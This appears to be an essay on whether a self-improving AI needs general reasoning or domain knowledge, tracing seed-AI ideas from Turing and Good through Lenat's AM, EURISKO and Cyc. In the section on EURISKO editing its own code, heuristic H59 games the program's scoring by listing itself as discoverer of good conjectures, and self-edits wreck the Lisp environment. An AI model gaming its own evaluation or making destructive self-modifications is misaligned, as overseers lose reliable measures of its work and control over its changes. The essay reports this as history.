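# Does a self-improving AI need general reasoning skill or domain knowledge? The dispute and the early seed-AI designs

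## What the dispute is about

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could improve its own program and then use the improved program to find further improvements. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. Researchers still disagree about what such a system must have at the start. Some think skill at reasoning matters most, especially reasoning about the system's own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky leaned this way in a series of design papers between 1998 and 2002. Others think a large stock of knowledge matters more. Douglas Lenat came to that view after building EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules, and then spent decades on Cyc, a hand-built store of everyday facts.

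Suppose a programmer wants to improve a program that makes other programs run faster, and tries running it on its own source code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sketches what would probably happen. The first pass might make the optimiser 20% faster, a second pass over the faster code might add 3%, and after a few more rounds the gain would fall to zero. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The gains stop because the optimiser has a fixed set of tricks. Using them on itself makes it faster but gives it no new tricks, so it runs out of improvements to find.

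To keep improving, the stalled optimiser might need the ability to invent tricks that nobody gave it, which is a matter of reasoning. It might only need many more tricks of the kind an experienced compiler engineer knows, which is a matter of knowledge. Or it might need knowledge about itself, such as which of its parts does the searching and why the search stops where it does. The stall fits all three diagnoses about equally well, so the terms need to be used carefully.

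### Getting better at getting better

Yampolskiy sorts self-changing programs by how much they gain. Self-modification alone brings no gain, as when some computer viruses rewrite their own code just to hide from scanners. Self-improvement makes a program better at its task. A genetic algorithm, which tunes a program by trial and selection against a fixed score, does this, usually with large gains early and small ones later. Recursive self-improvement also requires that improvements to the system increase its ability to make further improvements. The self-applied optimiser doesn't qualify because it only gains speed.

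Yampolskiy also doesn't count buying more memory as self-improvement, because he argues that a bigger machine is no better at improving itself. This seems too strict, since a system that searches for improvements can search further with more memory. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) includes extra computing power among the things a system can reinvest in.

A seed AI, a term Yudkowsky coined, is an AI that would start such a process and carry it on. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI as one that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite that code and its architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to do so again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to build new infrastructure quickly, by which he meant nanotechnology.

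The most important word in this definition is "understands". Rob Harris, Yudkowsky's correspondent, asked how anyone was going to make a program understand anything. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, answered with a link to a design document and its section on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. Later definitions do not require understanding. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a seed AI as a modest AI that can bootstrap itself into an impressive one by improving its architecture. *Seed AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes a program that begins with "minimal intelligence". Such a program does not understand its own source code in any ordinary sense, so the later definitions allow starting points that the 1999 definition excludes.

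In the message in which he defined seed AI, Yudkowsky also complained of a "general reasoning" fallacy that, in his view, had kept AI researchers away from domain-specific thinking for decades, so it would also be a mistake to count him simply as a supporter of general reasoning.

### Architecture and content

A system's architecture is its fixed organisation: its parts, how they represent things, and how they learn and infer. Its content is whatever its builders put in or it has since learned, including facts, concepts, rules and skills. Researchers working on Soar, a long-running attempt to write one program that accounts for many kinds of human thinking, use this distinction most carefully. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes such an architecture as task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge.

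Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, put the relationship in a formula:

behaviour = architecture × content

Architecture and content are multiplied because, to do anything, a system needs both content and an architecture to process it. So nobody in this dispute can sensibly hold that either factor is dispensable. They disagree about which one is scarce.

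The formula does not define the boundary between architecture and content, which depends on the level of analysis. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a word processor. For someone writing a book chapter, it is architecture, a fixed set of commands that works on any text, but at the level of the computer it is content, one more program to run. A seed AI complicates the distinction further because it reads its own source code as content and then runs the edited version as architecture. Its architecture is therefore fixed only between rewrites.

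### Facts, programming expertise and self-models

The word "knowledge" is also ambiguous. It can mean facts about the world, programming expertise (knowing how to write and change software), or a self-model, which represents the system's own parts and how they behave so that the system can predict and change them. Someone who says that knowledge must come first could mean any of these, and a system can have one without the others.

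Hall (2007) forecast in *Self-improving AI* that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". The forecast was wrong about programming, but the kind of system it describes is conceivable. An artificial secretary could have a great deal of factual knowledge about people, offices and travel, yet be unable to write code and not know how its own memory works.

Conversely, the optimiser has expertise in transforming code but no facts about anything outside code. It also has no self-model, since it treats its own source file like any other file.

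The remaining example comes from robotics. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes researchers who want to build a robot with the social abilities of an infant, including the ability to recognise itself and tell itself apart from others. Such a robot would have a modest self-model, and it could have one without knowing what a program or a city is. To rewrite its own code, a self-improving program would need a model of its software, and a model of its own arm would be little help.

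Human programmers have plenty of factual knowledge and programming expertise, but they have hardly any working model of their own neurons and couldn't edit them anyway. Yudkowsky relies heavily on this limitation. Agriculture, science and computers all brought benefits, but nobody could use those benefits to give themselves a larger brain or better low-level mental algorithms. On this view, human history is weak evidence about how fast a system with access to its own code would improve.

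In practice, the kinds of knowledge depend on each other. Hall reports Lou Steinberg's remark that automatic programming languished after the early 1980s because a machine needs arbitrary knowledge of the world to understand a specification much simpler than the program itself. A customer who asks for a payroll system, for example, leaves nearly all the requirements unstated. How far this applies to self-improvement depends on the request. An AI needs little knowledge of the world to interpret "run faster", but it needs some knowledge of chemistry to interpret "get better at chemistry".

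### Beginning, speed and growth

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One is what a system needs to start improving itself. Another is what limits the speed of its progress after that. A third is whether what grows as it improves is its store of facts, its skills, or the mechanisms it uses to think.

The strongest doubt about starting self-improvement is whether any system can do it at all. Hall reports a dictum with a fairly strong following in AI, the "bootstrap fallacy", that the idea of an unboundedly self-improving machine is a mistake. It was based on decades of learning programs that started well and then stalled. Hall accepted this record but rejected the generalisation, and thought there might be a threshold of learning ability above which a system can improve without limit. Chimpanzees are below it, since they learn plenty but will never create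 even a chimp-level AI. The scientific community seems to be above it, since there is no visible limit to what science can learn. This argument is suggestive at best, because the community's success doesn't show how much of the ability lies in each scientist and how much in the books and instruments they share.

Yudkowsky approaches the speed question by asking how much new improvement a system gets from using an earlier one. He borrows the number k from reactor physics, where it is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

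For a case below 1, suppose an amount of work *w* on self-improvement returns only log(*w*). Adding that return to the original work gives log(*w* + log(*w*)) on the next round, and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round returns about 6.908 and the second about 6.915. The third is the same as the second to five significant figures, so the system gains almost nothing from using its own improvements.

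The reactor also shows why whether growth sustains itself and how fast it happens are separate questions. In the first human-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. With the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small fraction of the neutrons had not come out late. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on k, but its pace depends heavily on the delay between generations. For an AI system, the delay might be the time it takes to run an experiment or learn a new subject.

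Proudfoot recounts that Alan Turing hoped a learning machine would show "a sort of snowball effect", in which the more it had learned, the easier it would be for it to learn more. Turing's machine would get better at learning by gaining knowledge, whereas in Yudkowsky's 1999 definition the program and its architecture change as well.

One person can answer "reasoning" to one of these questions and "knowledge" to another without contradiction, as Hall did. He thought a machine needs general learning ability to start improving itself, and he advised programming that first and letting the machine learn the rest. But he thought the speed of improvement depends largely on knowledge. People take about a decade to become expert in a field, including AI programming, and a scientific community needs time to develop a theory before engineers can spend more time making it work. Hall therefore expected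 a slow takeoff that would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

### Turing's child machine and Good's ultraintelligent machine

Most of this dispute goes back to two older proposals. Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and guessed that it would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his pace the work would take a million days, which sixty people could complete in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

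Turing wanted a quicker method than writing an adult mind directly, so he suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Educating the program might take about as much work as educating a human child. Hall estimates that work at a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, which is under 1% of the labour of writing the adult mind directly.

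Turing assumed a starting point with very little knowledge, a small mechanism for learning, and a teacher. He also considered a child machine with a complete system of logic built in, whose memory would consist largely of definitions and propositions. Some of these would tell the machine which step of reasoning to try next, so part of what looks like reasoning skill would be knowledge stored in its memory. One might tell it, for example, not to use a slower method when it has proved another to be quicker. Turing wrote that such choices separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, and that the machine might work some of them out for itself.

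The child machine learns, but it is not a seed AI because the experimenter redesigns it, teaching one version, seeing how well it learns and then trying another. Turing compared this to evolution with an intelligent judge in place of natural selection. His own trials did not get far, and Proudfoot reports that Turing found one attempt "disappointing" because the machine learned so slowly.

I. J. Good had discussed the child machine with Turing and Donald Michie at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

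The conclusion follows easily because the argument starts with a machine that is already better than every human designer. It doesn't explain how a lesser machine could reach that level, which is the part in dispute. It also leaves out the possibility that the difficulty of each new design grows faster than the designer's ability, in which case k falls below 1 and the explosion dies out.

Good's views on how to build the first such machine were close to Turing's. He expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, with people choosing its parameters by trial and error. He thought recalling the right piece of knowledge would be harder than storing it. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine of the 1960s could already hold that many.

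He was also wary of machines that look clever because of what someone has stored in their memory. A chess program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings useless.

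## EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules

Good's worry about programs that look clever because of what someone stored in them applies closely to AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis at Stanford. AM rediscovered much of elementary mathematics and then stopped making discoveries. Lenat spent the next six years on a successor, EURISKO, which could revise the rules that guided its own search. His report describes in unusual detail what happened when EURISKO edited itself.

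### AM

Lenat (1976) started his program, AM, with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, equality and deletion, but left out numbers and proof. AM stored each concept as a record with 25 facets, including its definition, its examples, its generalisations and its worth. Most facets began blank, and all AM did was choose a facet of some concept and try to fill it in.

A concept's definition was a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp that returned true if a given object was an example of the concept. The definition of "set of sets" checked that the object was a set and that every member of it was also a set. AM got many of its new concepts by editing code like this. When it replaced "set" with "list" throughout that definition, it got a working definition of "list of lists".

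AM always had far more facets and edits to try than it could work through, so Lenat wrote 243 heuristics to guide it. One was to try a weaker version of a test when about ten times as many objects failed it as passed. Some heuristics filled in facets or created concepts. Others added tasks to an agenda, which listed each task with reasons for doing it, and AM repeatedly took the task with the best reasons. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems in one hour.

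AM got to numbers through the heuristic about tests that usually fail. It looked for pairs of equal sets, found hardly any, and produced a weaker test that compares only size. An operation called CANONIZE then searched for a way to rewrite collections so that any two of the same size would become identical, and found that it could replace every member with the symbol T. Three apples and three pears both become three Ts, which can represent the number three. Haase (1987) points out in *Discovery Systems* that Lenat, not AM, named these collections "Numbers" and so connected them with arithmetic.

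AM then defined multiplication, inverted it to get divisors, and used a heuristic about extreme cases to find the numbers with the fewest divisors, the primes. Later it restricted addition to primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

Then progress slowed. The definitions of AM's new concepts grew from a couple of lines of Lisp to half a page, and editing them rarely produced anything useful. AM was now working in number theory with heuristics that Lenat had written for sets. It had many more concepts, but its methods for finding new ones had not changed, much as with the optimiser that runs on its own source code.

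### How EURISKO works

Lenat's first explanation was that AM could not produce new heuristics for the subjects it reached. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* describes heuristics as "compiled hindsight", and on that view a program with a long record of its own successes and failures should be able to compile its own. So he planned to have the program explore heuristics as a subject, alongside sets and numbers.

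*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) sets out the procedure Lenat wanted EURISKO to follow. The program gathers data about its newest concepts, looks for patterns, turns them into hypotheses and tests those. When a group of hypotheses proves useful, it defines new terms that make them shorter to state, then repeats the cycle with the new terms. AM already did roughly this. Lenat added that the program should occasionally derive new heuristics from its experience and, more rarely still, change how it represents its knowledge. Heuristics guide every step, including the creation of new heuristics.

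Lenat's *EURISKO*, also from 1983, describes the program's design. The program stores everything in units. A unit is a record for one thing, and its slots hold that thing's properties. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, has slots for the classes it belongs to, the damage it does, who typed it in, and how useful it has been on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each kind of slot has a unit too. The unit for the slot IsA, which lists the classes a thing belongs to, records that Examples is its inverse, so EURISKO updates one whenever it changes the other.

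Heuristics are also units. One slot of a heuristic holds a quick test of whether it might be relevant, and another holds a slower, more careful one. Other slots hold particular kinds of action, such as defining a concept, making a conjecture or printing a message. Because heuristics are units, a heuristic that edits units can edit other heuristics, or itself, just as it would edit a mathematical concept or a spaceship.

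Lenat follows one heuristic, H12, through such an edit. H12 had a long record of use, and another heuristic recommends trying to generalise any operator that has often succeeded. EURISKO made a variant of H12 by changing an AND to an OR in the quick relevance test. The variant passed the quick test much more often but the careful test no more often, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have blocked the change. One banned replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, another banned generalising the quick test at all, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these bans were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and kept records. The ban on replacing AND with OR survived, as did a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

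This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because the surviving rules made EURISKO a little better at editing rules. But they only helped it avoid one kind of bad edit, and Lenat doesn't measure how much time that saved.

EURISKO's control loop is also a set of units. The loop selects something to work on, works on it, and reviews the outcome. EURISKO runs this loop at three levels, choosing first a topic such as number theory, then a task within the topic, then a heuristic to apply to the task. Because the loop is stored in units, EURISKO can report to the user what it is doing and why, catch a new heuristic whose quick test runs slower than its careful one, and detect that it is probably stuck in an infinite loop.

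But Lenat originally chose the arrangement so that EURISKO could rewrite the loop, and this never worked. He wrote that such changes had "always resulted in bugs", and he blamed "an inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on". EURISKO held a large part of its architecture as content, as a seed AI would, which made the architecture easy to change. But it had neither the programming expertise nor the self-model to change it well.

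### Mathematics and the Traveller fleets

For mathematics, Lenat worked with W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon to condense AM's 243 heuristics into fifty that covered most of the same ground. EURISKO started with about 200 mathematical concepts and considered another thousand in about 500 hours. It scored 200 of the new concepts as interesting, and people who inspected them later agreed. Eleven of those 200 were useful new heuristics, about one every 45 hours, and seven were useful new kinds of slot.

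One of the new heuristics is that a program that will use an inverse function even once should look for a fast way to compute it. EURISKO derived this after it had multiplied numbers quickly but spent a long time listing all the ways to factor them. This is good advice about computing in general, but EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the kind Lenat had thought AM lacked. He suggested that mathematicians may already have found what there was to find, or that his traditional way of organising the mathematics may have been too rigid.

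EURISKO did better at Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design spaceship fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game. EURISKO then used 1,300 hours of computer time to simulate battles between its designs and derive design rules from the results. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982. Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before the first win.

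Lenat openly said that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rules, not principles of naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped, because the other players kept to designs that would make sense in a real war.

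About every twelve hours of running time, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the Traveller win and EURISKO with 40%, and said neither could have won alone. The results therefore reflect their combined work and give little idea of how long EURISKO would have kept improving without him.

EURISKO's results give some evidence about how general a useful heuristic is. The program's stock included the "weak methods" of AI, which assume almost nothing about the subject, such as generate-and-test (producing candidates and checking them). Lenat reports that few of these ever produced a useful result, so their scores fell. Very narrow heuristics were vulnerable to changes in the subject, and the new Traveller rules of 1982 made many of EURISKO's best ones useless. Moderately general heuristics held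 up best. One of them recommends designs that are nearly but not quite extreme, and EURISKO used it to design a key ship for the 1982 fleet quickly. This favours domain knowledge over fully general methods, at least for a program with EURISKO's limited ability to apply a general method to a particular case.

### EURISKO on its own code

Lenat wrote units for 200 of the most common functions in Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp that EURISKO ran in. About half of EURISKO's own functions also had units, though he had meant to cover all of them. These units let EURISKO gather data about pieces of its own program just as it did about numbers or ships.

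The Interlisp functions EQ and EQUAL both test whether two things are the same. EQUAL compares their contents. EQ is faster because it only checks whether they are the same object in memory. If a program builds the list (A B) twice, the two lists are EQUAL but not EQ.

The units for EQ and EQUAL began with no link between them. EURISKO recorded cases in which each test passed and failed, and conjectured that EQ is a special case of EQUAL. This is true, since any pair that passes EQ also passes EQUAL. A heuristic then suggested trying EQ first and running EQUAL only if EQ failed. To Lenat's surprise, this was faster than running EQUAL alone. A small bug in Interlisp had made EQUAL slow when both arguments were the same object. Somebody fixed the bug immediately after EURISKO exposed it.

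EURISKO then went through parts of its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ and EQ with EQUAL. Changing EQ to EQUAL was usually useless, and changing EQUAL to EQ usually introduced a bug, because EQ treats two separately built copies of the same list as different. Occasionally a change was an improvement. The poor record didn't surprise Lenat, since he had written the code fairly carefully and had usually picked the right test already.

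This came from a general heuristic: if a function f can often do the job of a function g with less computation, replace g with f wherever possible. EURISKO specialised it into a rule for Lisp programmers: "If you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time". Lenat recognised the rule as valid, and it is, but the difficulty is in telling when EQ will do. A programmer has to know where the two objects being compared come from and whether anything has copied them along the way. EURISKO had almost no information about the places where its own code called these functions.

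This supports the case for reasoning as well as the case for knowledge. A system without that information could have worked it out by reasoning about how the objects moved through the code, but EURISKO couldn't do that either.

Other experiments did more damage. EURISKO defined the class of objects that are always EQ when they are EQUAL, which turned out to be Lisp's atoms, the basic symbols that programs build lists from. It then began overwriting memory attached to the atoms, which wrecked the Lisp environment it was running in. Lenat found this hard to prevent. EURISKO also tried replacing APPEND, which joins two lists by copying, with NCONC, which is faster because it alters one of the originals. After these episodes, it formed a category of functions that are fast but dangerous.

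EURISKO learned a similar lesson about the word AND. One way to generalise a piece of code is to delete one of the conditions that AND joins. In Lisp, however, AND sometimes means "do these in order". For example, the first condition may check that a list has any members before the second examines its first member. Without the check, the program may fail on an empty list. After breaking code this way, EURISKO acquired a piece of programming expertise, a heuristic that separates the two uses of AND and recommends deleting conditions only where their order doesn't matter.

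Lenat concluded that a large program is in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change will nearly always produce an error. EURISKO succeeded at changing programs only when the functions it changed were stored in units, where each slot held a small piece of code of a known type. For a slot that defined new concepts, for instance, EURISKO had a record of what the code should look like, what it was for, and how long it should take (about ten seconds for each new unit). With this information most edits were meaningful, whereas in a long stretch of ordinary Lisp almost none were. The slots gave EURISKO a partial self-model, which Lenat had largely built by hand.

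Access to its own code also let EURISKO interfere with its own scoring. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, quickly rose to a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat was excited but at first couldn't see why it scored so well. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture. Because any safeguard Lenat wrote would be code that the heuristics could change, he eventually put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the system could not modify. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should delete them, but by luck that heuristic was among the first EURISKO deleted.

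### Missing heuristics or the wrong representation

From 1976 onwards, Lenat tried to produce new heuristics by applying AM's heuristics to each other, which should have worked if AM had stalled only for lack of new ones. But "time after time", he wrote, "the results were terrible". He then asked why the same method had worked so well on mathematics.

His answer was that AM had really been searching among short pieces of Lisp rather than among mathematical concepts. Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, so many common mathematical ideas take only a line or two to write in it, and a small change to one of those lines often gives another sensible idea, as when "set of sets" becomes "list of lists". Heuristics have no such relationship with Lisp. In the early versions of EURISKO, each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, either of which could run to more than a page, and a small random change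 to a page of code nearly always ruins it.

Over six years Lenat divided those pages among more and more kinds of slot. For example, when he saw that many heuristics ended by printing something, he made a slot for final printing and took the print commands out of the THEN parts. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. Lenat says the same simple edits that had failed earlier began to produce a high percentage of useful heuristics, though he doesn't state the percentage.

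EURISKO also defined some new kinds of slots itself. One of its heuristics was to split any kind of slot that had about three times as many entries as the average. When EURISKO was designing computer chips, some devices had hundreds of entries under Parts, so it split that slot into separate ones for gates, wires, doped regions and so on. On average it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat thought this ability would matter a great deal in the long run, because the set of slots is the vocabulary in which the program does everything else.

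The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies. If the program lacks heuristics, its builder should add more or add a way to generate them. If the representation is at fault, more heuristics may not help, because most of the edits they guide will still fail. Lenat came to think that finding new heuristics was important but that having a suitable representation was "even more necessary". In a self-improving program, the representation also determines which changes are small, and therefore which changes the program is likely to try.

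The evidence for this is a before-and-after comparison, but over those six years Lenat also changed the heuristics, the subjects and the control loop. He admitted his argument was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for success from the same runs he used them to explain.

The episodes with EURISKO's own code support him better, because they come closer to a controlled comparison. With the same heuristics and the same machine, EURISKO did well on functions in units and badly on functions in ordinary Lisp. Lenat observed that a discovery program can experiment directly only in subjects that exist inside the computer, including programming. EURISKO could run its altered code and see what happened, so a lack of experiments doesn't explain its failures. The comparison isn't perfect, since the functions that Lenat had put into units may have been the easier ones.

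### The argument over why AM worked

Other researchers doubted that anyone could learn much from AM, given how Lenat had described it. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna made it their main example of a bad habit in AI research, building an impressive program without stating clearly what theory it supports. They wrote in *AM* (1984) that the program's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, warns that readers accept a written theory because the program exists, even when the theory doesn't match the program in detail. This objection is serious here because every argument about what AM lacked depends on knowing how it worked.

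Lenat had heard similar criticism before. In a message titled *Your Paper on Heuristics*, Bobrow (1981) complained that Lenat's draft read like a funding proposal and that the advertising hid the results.

Lenat and Brown replied to Ritchie and Hanna in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which directly followed their article in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. They describe the missing-heuristics explanation as the apparent one, then turn to representation and the question of "where the meaning really resides" in a concept that a program has discovered. AM's numbers are a good test case, because the program had collections of Ts, which Lenat understood as numbers. This is a thoughtful answer to why AM's edits so often produced something a mathematician would recognise. It does less to address Ritchie and Hanna's complaint, because readers would still have to check even a better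 theory of AM against the program.

Kenneth Haase reimplemented EURISKO at MIT as a program called Cyrano. Its prototype closely followed the original's representation and control structure, and it reproduced about half of AM's reported performance (Haase 1986, *Discovery Systems*). This is decent evidence that AM's results didn't depend on some trick Lenat had left out of his account, though the other half of the performance remains unexplained.

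Haase thought the representation explanation was correct but incomplete. He agreed that Lisp's fit with mathematics accounts for AM's start, but argued that a program that keeps discovering things must also be able to build on each discovery to make the next. His example of a part that failed this requirement was CANONIZE, which worked by recognising a few ways to edit a list, such as reordering or deleting its members. Its great success was the collection of identical Ts, which has hardly any structure left for those edits to work on. CANONIZE therefore had no further use after it produced numbers, and AM used it exactly once.

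In the redesigned Cyrano, the corresponding operation creates the class of all lists with five members, the class of all lists with six, and so on, rather than picking one sample collection to stand for each size. These classes are full concepts, which the same operation can sort into further classes. Operations carry over too, so joining two lists end to end becomes adding two numbers. Haase hoped that Cyrano would go on in this way to modular arithmetic and fractions.

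When a program feeds its results back in, the search grows very quickly. Suppose a program starts with AM's 115 concepts and has a single operation that combines any two. The first round gives 115², or 13,225, combinations. If the program keeps them all, the second round gives about 175 million. Such a program needs a way to discard most of what it could make, and in 1987 Haase wrote that Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show how. His requirement explains why AM stopped, but Cyrano had yet to show whether meeting it is enough to keep a program going.

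By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation, that his programs knew too little about the everyday world. Yudkowsky would later propose that EURISKO lacked insight into its own workings. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, complained in *Lenat's AM program* (1987) that more than ten years after AM, nobody had rigorously tested Lenat's explanations, so nobody understood why the program had worked. Lenat had done some experiments for his thesis. AM kept working under many kinds of interference, depended heavily on a few concepts such as equality, and was almost as productive when he added concepts from plane geometry. But these experiments don't show which explanation is right.

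Dietterich hypothesized that AM's ways of combining concepts led to so many interesting results that neither the heuristics nor the Lisp mattered much. If so, a blind search would have found the same things but taken longer. He cited Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon University, whose program applied a set of operators by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more, without editing the internal code of any concept. Haase's analysis partly supports this, since he counted multiplication as one step from AM's starting point and divisors as five, close enough for an exhaustive search to reach. Shen's result weakens the claim that AM needed Lisp, but the builder still contributes by choosing operators that lead to arithmetic so quickly.

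It also says little about EURISKO's harder subjects. In one, a simulation of evolving animals, Lenat reports that random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics progressed rapidly. For example, animals that had improved while becoming worse at fighting had also become more alert to predators, so one heuristic made those two changes more likely to occur together.

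## The argument that knowledge must come first

Lenat's third explanation for why AM and EURISKO stopped making discoveries, that they knew too little, grew into a general theory of intelligence. He wrote it up with Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued that how well a program performs depends mainly on how much it knows, in learning as in any other task. They concluded that people would have to enter a very large body of knowledge by hand before any program could learn much for itself. They expanded the paper in 1991, and Lenat spent the rest of his career working to enter that knowledge.

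They thought the evidence was overwhelming for their first premise and strong for their second, but they claimed only moderate support for the research plan they drew from these premises.

### The Knowledge Principle

The first premise, the Knowledge Principle, is that a system performs well at a difficult task "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Knowledge here includes facts, concepts, representations, methods, models, metaphors and heuristics, so it covers much of what other people would call skill.

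John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", read a draft and sent both men a long letter in June 1987. He pointed out that everyone had always accepted the need for domain-specific knowledge, so they presumably meant something stronger. In their account, AI researchers of the 1960s had credited a program's success to its reasoning processes, and they cited the Advice Taker, which McCarthy himself had proposed, as an example. Their stronger claim was that most of the power lay in the knowledge base, and that only a small part of any field's knowledge carries over to other fields without losing most of its usefulness. A long search for a solution takes a lot of effort, but storing the answer takes little, so experts accumulate answers.

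Lenat and Feigenbaum argue that a program can't acquire all its knowledge by search, because it needs a search method first. It could find that method through another search, but the regress has to end in knowledge the program already has. This is correct, but it only shows that a system must start with some knowledge, and a few hundred lines of search code would be enough.

They also describe three thresholds of knowledge that apply to any task. Below the well-formedness threshold, a system knows too little even to state the problem. Between that and the competence threshold, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last, until the system performs like a typical practitioner. Further knowledge mostly helps with rare cases, and past the total expert threshold it helps very little. They estimate that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough for competence in many useful tasks, and that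 about as many again take a system most of the way from competence to total expertise.

If this is right, a self-improving program that studied only compilers would gain quickly at first and then slow down, even if it kept learning about them. It would need new subjects to keep making large gains. But the thresholds come from experience building expert systems, and the curve that Lenat and Feigenbaum draw through them has no measurements on it.

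### Dendral and the 43 million structures

Their best numbers come from Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and his Stanford colleagues began in the 1960s. Dendral took a chemical formula and readings from laboratory instruments and worked out how the atoms in the molecule were joined. In one typical problem the formula was C₂₀H₄₃N. Its 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom can be joined in a huge number of ways. The table gives the number of candidate structures that remained as Dendral used more sources of knowledge, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts.

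| Knowledge added | Structures left | Reduction factor | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology (limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 | – | – |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 | 2.91 | 1.5 |
| Heuristics for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.20 | 0.3 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 | 1,074,648 | 20.0 |

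NMR is nuclear magnetic resonance, a way of probing a molecule with magnetic fields and radio waves. Counting halvings compares the rows more fairly than counting the structures removed, because each source multiplies the effect of the others. Getting from 43 million candidates to one takes about 25 halvings, and the NMR rules account for 20 of them. Lenat and Feigenbaum remark that a blind search with 43 million processors could have matched this speed-up, perhaps by 1995, whereas in 1965 researchers could already get the knowledge they needed by talking to chemists.

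This is good evidence that knowledge can replace search. It also seems to favour specific knowledge over general, since first principles removed only 16% of the candidates they were given. But these results depend on the order in which the sources were applied. First principles might have removed far more candidates if they had come before the mass spectrometry heuristics, and if the NMR rules had come first, the other sources might have had almost no candidates left to remove.

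The last row also combines a rule with a measurement. The earlier rules left a million possible structures, and general chemistry could not determine which one was in the sample. The NMR reading provided that information, and the rules allowed Dendral to use it. When an answer depends on a measurement, a self-improving system would likewise need both the reading and rules for using it.

The table doesn't show any learning. People supplied the knowledge for each row, and solving this problem left Dendral no better at the next one. The counts also depend on a procedure that can list all the candidate structures, which is more mathematics than chemistry. A companion program, Meta-Dendral, is more relevant to self-improvement. From a collection of known molecules and their spectra, it worked out new rules for how one small family of steroids breaks up in a mass spectrometer. It relied on built-in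 heuristics about what a plausible rule looks like, so it fits the view that a program needs knowledge in order to learn, though only in a very narrow subject.

### Brittleness and breadth

Expert systems gave the Knowledge Principle wider support. Mycin, which gave medical advice, worked backwards exhaustively from possible conclusions to the evidence for them. R1, which the computer maker DEC had used since 1981, worked forwards just as exhaustively. Neither used sophisticated reasoning, and both performed well because of their rules.

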